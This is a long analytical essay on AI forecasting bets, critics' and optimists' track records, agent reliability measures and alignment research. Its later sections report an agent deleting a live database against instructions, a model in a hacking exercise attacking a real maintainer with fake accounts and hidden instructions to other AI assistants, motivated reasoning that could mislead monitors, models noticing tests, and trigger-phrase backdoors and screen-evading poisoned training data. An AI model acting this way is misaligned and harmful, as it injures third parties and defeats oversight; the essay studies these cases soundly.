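Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 100% scores 1, the worst possible score.

### Scott Alexander's bet on pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when a prompt asked for lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. According to Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, Marcus thought such composition failures showed that general intelligence would need fundamentally new approaches. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that newer models usually fix the errors critics point out. A reader called Vitor objected that truly solving composition was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence, and he and Alexander bet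 $100.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet between Alexander and Vitor. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would decide if the two disagreed.

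Alexander declared victory after three months. Readers protested, so Surge AI had its professional labellers judge the pictures. They accepted only one scene, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

| Date | Model | Scenes correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
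| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

People disagreed about the pictures even though the bet's terms were written down. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, credited Imagen 3 with four scenes, while Alexander credited it with three. Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, were too optimistic about the timing. They put the probability at 90% on the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022). No model won that year, which gives them a Brier score of 0.81.

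Alexander clearly won the bet, since GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try. But he originally expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research", and by the outside graders' standard the models were still one scene short after 19 months. The terms also allowed any kind of model, so the result doesn't show whether greater scale or a change of method fixed the errors.

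The terms were lenient about reliability as well. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly only one time in five. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Such a model would get at least three of the five scenes right about 99% of the time, even though four in five of its pictures would be wrong.

*Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, by Marcus, conceded that Alexander had won his bet but disputed his suggestion that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed all four times. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had also reported a failure,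 on a prompt about a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

Some of Marcus's examples are out of date. Marcus reported in *Image generation* that in June 2025 Google's Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. The following April, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle. One successful picture doesn't show how often the model gets such scenes right, but this one combines more unusual relations than the prompt Imagen 4 failed on.

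### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus himself made a much larger bet in December 2024, against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A jointly chosen panel of judges will decide. Developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost (around a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work), but ten completely separate systems would not count.

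At these odds, Brundage needs to be at least 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91% sure of winning to expect to break even, while Marcus needs only 9%. The bet is therefore strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but almost no evidence of Marcus's, as both of them pointed out. Early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

The judges have not ruled, and the verdicts in this table are unofficial.

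| Task | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it without inventing anything | Open | Requires a sense of humour as well as accurate answers |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met | Models may already have passed by the end of 2025 |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without hallucinations | Open | One invented fact is a failure |
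| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Partly met | Models solve most of the small games in ARC-AGI-3, but many video games are far larger |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open | One invented case is a failure |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partly met | Models can write programs of this size, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are much stricter |
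| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Depends on taste | Judges would have to agree on literary merit |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Depends on taste | Judges would have to agree on dramatic merit |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputable | Models have solved famous problems, but mostly in mathematics and often with help |
| Translate published proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably met | Models do this for new research, but the agreed test is 20 correct out of 20 |

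The verdict on novels relies partly on *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, which judged that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task at the end of 2025. On programming, software engineering (SWE) is easiest for models when they can check the result, as the title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests. For proofs, OpenAI's Lean version of its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so judges would have to decide whether it counts as a translation.

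Creative work may be further off. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions, asked whether a model could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed game. Two AI models acting as judges agreed that none could yet.

Even if models complete the other seven tasks, Brundage still needs a book, a screenplay or a scientific discovery. The discovery looks like his best chance. The judges would have to accept mathematics as science, accept a solution to a known problem as "paradigm-shifting", and find a result that needed little human help. Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, but most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

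Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Fewer than eight would be much weaker evidence against it, because very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery either.

### Marcus's yearly forecasts

Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marked this correct. He deserves credit for giving a definite number and date, though it is usually safe to predict that no system will pass five very demanding milestones within a year. For 2026, he predicted that humanoid household robots would be "all demo and very little product", and the year is not quite over.

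In a Fortune article in June 2022, he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet on the future of AI.

His lists of things that particular models cannot do have held up less well. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post, starts with a January 2020 essay in which Marcus presented easy problems that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, failed to solve. He took these failures as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches, but later models solved most of the problems. The same happened with his later lists. Although the lists accurately described the models he tested, they were a poor guide to what the next model could do.

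### A dataset of 2,218 claims

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, made a broader count in March 2026. It covered 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022. Anthropic's Claude scored each claim against the evidence as of 2 March. ChatGPT made a separate assessment, grouped into 164 themes and based on the AI companies' documents.

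In the overall results, Marcus was more often right than wrong on claims that could be checked. In a Hacker News thread displayed on the site frontpage, davegoldblatt called the overall accuracy "a distraction" and pointed to differences between topics. The evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. It was strongest against his claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which he made more often as the contradictions accumulated.

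Repetition distorts a total like this. Suppose a critic makes one correct claim in 100 posts and ten incorrect claims once each. Counting every statement gives an accuracy of 100/110, or 91%, while counting each distinct claim once gives 1/11, or 9%.

Many of the claims were also too easy to get right. One reader in the same discussion found that the supported claims included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" and "loads of things scale, but not at all". Others were opinions or statements about a single product demonstration. Such claims can be true whether or not Marcus understood where deep learning was going.

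Using AI graders is a further weakness. Claude's part of the dataset gives a verdict for each claim but no reasons or sources, and davegoldblatt accepted that nobody could audit the individual verdicts. Lenz compared five leading systems on recent real-world claims and found that they frequently reached different verdicts. A critic who says that language models make confident mistakes would have little reason to trust their finding that the evidence supports 57% of his claims about hallucinations.

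The grades also depend on the cut-off date. In March 2026 every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs would not appear for months. A grader working in December would probably mark more of Marcus's claims about reasoning as contradicted. The differences between topics are a useful guide to where to look, but the total should not count as a track record.

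### Scoring the optimists

Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon outperform them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) treats 2021 as the deadline and marks the forecast as missed. The remark combined a forecast about reading scans with one about the profession, and progress in reading scans could not by itself show whether radiologists would still be needed. A hospital that followed his advice would have gone years without training new radiologists.

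Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The table adds forecasts from *2025 in AI predictions*, including three whose outcomes became clearer in 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
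| Victor Taelin, a programmer, 2024 | His company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defined as proving theorems as well as he does | Missed |
| Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025 | Missed, but an OpenAI model solved one in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |
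| Elon Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than any human at anything", by the end of 2026 "for sure" | Not met by early December 2026 |
| Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, 2025 | AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year | Largely right, perhaps a few months early |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Too cautious |

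McLau's forecast scored 0.36 and was far more informative than Musk's 2025 forecast, which expressed no uncertainty. OpenAI did not expect more significant discoveries until 2028 or later, so even a leading AI company underestimated how quickly its models would improve at mathematics.

*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it could score had overestimated progress, but warned of selection bias. People who expect dramatic change soon are more likely to make notable short-term predictions, so the sample reflects their views more than those of AI researchers in general.

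Some optimists grade their own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* marked two of its ten predictions for the previous year correct, five partly correct and three wrong. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), the new edition ends with the forecast "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI. Anyone can therefore claim next year that the forecast came true or that it failed.

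### What experts expected

Survey evidence suggests that the critics' doubts about scaling are common among AI researchers. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that asked 475 researchers how likely scaling up current AI approaches was to achieve AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

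This is good evidence that Marcus's scaling claim was a mainstream view by then. It is not evidence that three quarters of researchers wanted symbolic components, because LeCun, who expects a different kind of neural network to be necessary, could have given the same answer as Marcus. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous, since someone who sees reasoning models as a continuation of earlier methods would read it more broadly than someone who considers them new.

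Definitions make an even bigger difference to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Lee reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed between April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050. It defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. By contrast, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50%. Both forecasts predate the autumn's mathematical results, and a majority opinion is weaker evidence about what networks can do than a test of them.

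### How both camps claim victory

Alexander and Marcus both came away from the picture bet believing that events had supported them, and each had a point. Alexander asked whether models had fixed the errors that critics named in 2022. Marcus asked whether models still made errors of the same kind. A model can improve enormously and still give both of them the answer they expect. If it gets 98% of unusual scenes right, somebody who tries 100 of them has a good chance of finding at least one failure:

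1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Marcus and Alexander also disagree about what Marcus originally claimed. In 2022, Marcus objected to Alexander's description of his view, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*. In a later exchange on Astral Codex Ten, he said his main claim in 2022 was that pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. A reader responded by citing Marcus's older statements about GPT-2 and noted that models now handled the examples he had given. The narrower claim about scaling has held up much better than the broader one that his examples had led many readers to believe.

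Audiences reward people who sound certain. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examined Zitron, a far more sweeping critic than Marcus. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and its profit 20%. Luu found the same habits among futurists. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil, who has forecast rapid technological progress for decades, say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7% had. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks provocative opinions bring attention and can become a personal brand that is hard to give up.

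Musk and Amodei run companies that need investors, and Marcus sells books and writes a newsletter for people who are sceptical of AI. These financial interests don't make their forecasts wrong, but they give all three another reason to publicize the successful ones.

Marcus's prediction about 2027 could still become a fair test if he and an optimist agreed on what "easy to find" means. They could have a program randomly combine objects and relations into 100 new scenes, give the same scenes to human illustrators, and choose in advance the error rate at which each side would concede.

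## Reliability of deployed systems and its bearing on alignment

A user who gets a wrong detail in a generated picture can try again, but an agent (a language model that acts by running programs and using websites) can make mistakes that nobody can undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

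The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. A model that behaves well on average can still fail this definition if it occasionally crosses a limit and nobody can predict when.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

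Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and that repeated attempts are independent. In k attempts, the chances are:

at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)^k
success every time: p^k

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 95% |

The middle column matters for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the attempts, while the last column matters to an airline whose AI agent issues refunds all day.

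Real tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent's average success rate doesn't show how consistent it is on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would solve about 66% of all the tasks at least once in five attempts and 34% all five times. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average, but it would solve 97% at least once and 3% all five times. GPT-5's pattern is easier to manage because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

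### Fifteen models on repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from aviation and nuclear engineering, where a good average is not enough for certification. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, and ran every task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

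| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, took similar actions and cost about the same | Outcomes varied in all models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up when tools failed, data formats changed or instructions had different wording | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many did worse after mere rewording |
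| Predictability | Whether a model's stated confidence matched its success rate and was higher for successes than for failures | The match improved noticeably, but on GAIA confidence became no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often a model broke rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the results were | Newer models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

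For consistency of outcomes, they took the share of successful runs on each task, p̂, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

Five successes in five runs score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three successes score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, leaving out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. This is good evidence for Marcus's reliability claim up to mid-2026, though it comes from two sets of tasks and one control program for each. Part of the consistency score drops when an agent reaches the same correct result by a different route, which many users would not mind.

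The clearest gains have been in calibrated confidence and rule-following, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers trained deliberately for both. If they are right, some of the unreliability reflects what developers have optimized for and is not a fixed property of neural networks.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, runs the model several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

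*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The figure also does not mean that the model can work unattended for 27 hours, because it refers to human working time and agents usually finish much faster than people.

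Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. With t for human time and H for the 50% horizon, both figures fit a curve of this form:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^0.53)

The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds, but that number is an artefact of the curve, and METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR (2026) also warns that its curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so progress on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. Anyone who needs 99% reliability has to measure it on their own tasks.

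Even the 50% time horizons are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) adds that multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same advance, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

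METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that METR-style time horizons at 80% success were 33 and 41 times as long as horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks differ, so the comparison does not refute METR's measurements, but it is a strong reason not to apply them to ordinary office work.

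### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The previous month, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

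The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The one with a rate of 4% gives 16 wrong answers, which is under 3% of its answers. A user can safely rely only on the second model, even though both answer the same number of questions correctly.

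*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, attributes hallucinations partly to the original training on text. Nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so a model cannot work it out from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that always answers will get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

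The other part concerns grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that admits ignorance has no chance, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
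|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model looks slightly better if accuracy is the only measure, though it made nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues proposed to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 points, a model that is right with probability c expects this from answering:

c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9

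The result is positive only if c is above 0.9, so a model does best by declining whenever it is less than 90% sure.

This explanation would apply to any program that learned arbitrary facts from text and whose developers rewarded guessing, whether or not it had symbols. Marcus was right that confident errors would persist in leading models. But a limit shared by all neural networks does not easily explain the gap between 59% and 4%. Kalai and colleagues also conclude that such errors are avoidable, because a model can decline to answer.

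### From a finite set of examples to conduct elsewhere

Inventing a birthday is a failure of knowledge or candour. Critics' claims about generalization seem to imply something more serious, that networks will also fail to keep to the conduct their developers intended. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can train and test a model's conduct in only a finite number of situations.
2. Users will put the model in situations that differ from all of these.
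3. Its conduct there therefore depends on how it generalizes from training.
4. Neural networks generalize poorly outside the range or the combinations that training covered.
5. So a model's good conduct in training is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

The first three steps are hard to dispute and apply to any system that learns from examples. The fourth is the critics' claim about generalization, which has held up well for small networks but poorly for recent large ones. The conclusion could still be true if that step were false, because a model may generalize competently from its training and still learn the wrong rule.

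*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives a simple example. The researchers trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the network still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the far right. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards throughout training. Marcus's even numbers were ambiguous in the same way, but his network could not copy the last digit, whereas the game-playing network had every ability it needed to get the coin.

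### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* states that an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its Claude Mythos 5 model. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI found no real-world harm. It had deliberately enabled internet access and run the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so 9 in 43 is not the rate in ordinary use.

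Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as simulated "personas". If this was a reasonable mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue, while a second program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

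With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Attacks became rare only when the researchers added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A direct prohibition therefore worked much better than the facts that made the attack wrong. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard because developers cannot write a prohibition for every case in advance. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have enough information about the training to tell.

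The failure does not look like a lack of ability, because Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion when asked and its bad arguments all pointed the same way. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, although many human programmers keep such files. It gave more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitoring program that reads it and finds an innocent explanation.

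AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, most of them several times, to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. More capable models might overcome those obstacles and so attack more often in this setting.

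Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attacked in only 0.3% of runs. But newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test, which weakens the evidence that better training can fix the problem. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs its output stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

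### How much a clean record can show

Other searches found less cause for concern. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four cases of unauthorized access that the company already knew about, but no others as severe.

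Dividing the 4 incidents by the 481 million transcripts would give a misleadingly low failure rate, because the model had no comparable opportunity in most of those transcripts. In all four incidents, a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. The relevant evidence is how the model behaves when it has such an opportunity.

Tests that create the opportunity involve far fewer runs. Opus 5.5 delivered no attack in 300 of AISI's simulated runs. If its true rate were 1% and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no attack would be:

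0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

So the result is barely enough to make a rate above 1% unlikely, and 1% would mean 10,000 attacks in a million such tasks. The 300 runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times each, which makes them less informative than 300 different scenarios. The calculation doesn't cover scenarios unlike those AISI wrote.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions suggests that good conduct learned in one setting may not carry over to others. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that bad conduct can carry over. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

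The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. When the training requests explained that the code was for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but stayed well behaved elsewhere. The network had apparently generalized from the intention the examples implied, which is far more abstract than anything in the code. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

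This counts against step 4 of the argument from generalization, because a network that learned only narrow patterns would have written bad code and changed in no other way. But it is not reassuring about alignment. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples that included security flaws only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have missed the problem.

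Screening the training data may not prevent such effects. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude try to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

Broad generalization can also help developers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. Whether behaviour generalizes beyond the training examples seems to depend on what those examples have in common, and nobody can yet predict this well enough to certify a model.

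### What depends on the critics' theory

Several practical conclusions follow from these observations regardless of why networks fail, but others hold only if the critics' claims about architecture are correct.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents should not take irreversible actions without review or containment | Observed error rates | Well supported for the models tested |
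| Good answers about right conduct do not establish good conduct | AISI's comparison of answers and actions | Well supported for hacking exercises, untested in most other work |
| Passing a finite set of tests does not guarantee good conduct in new situations | The limits of sampling, plus evidence that conduct changes with the setting | Well supported, and equally true of any system that learns from examples |
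| More capable models will not become aligned automatically | Trends across models, or an account of what training rewards | Plausible, but tests that models recognize make the trends hard to read |
| No purely neural system can be made to keep to its intended conduct | A limit that applies to all neural networks | Unsupported, since networks of broadly similar design differ enormously |
| Explicit rules would solve the problem | The hybrid claim, plus a way to state the intended limits as rules | True only for limits that a program can check |

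Someone who rejects everything Marcus has said about symbols should still accept the first three conclusions. The attack on the software project is not evidence that networks need symbolic machinery, because Mythos 5 handled code, plans and long chains of steps well enough to carry it out.

Symbolic rules are clearly useful for containment. A firewall that blocks every outside connection works the same way whatever the model has learned, which is the kind of guarantee Belle and Marcus want from symbolic components. AISI tightened the isolation of its tests after the incident. But many useful agents need the internet. A rule that let them use it but forbade them to harm real people would need a way to tell which accounts belonged to real people, a judgement Mythos 5 had got wrong.
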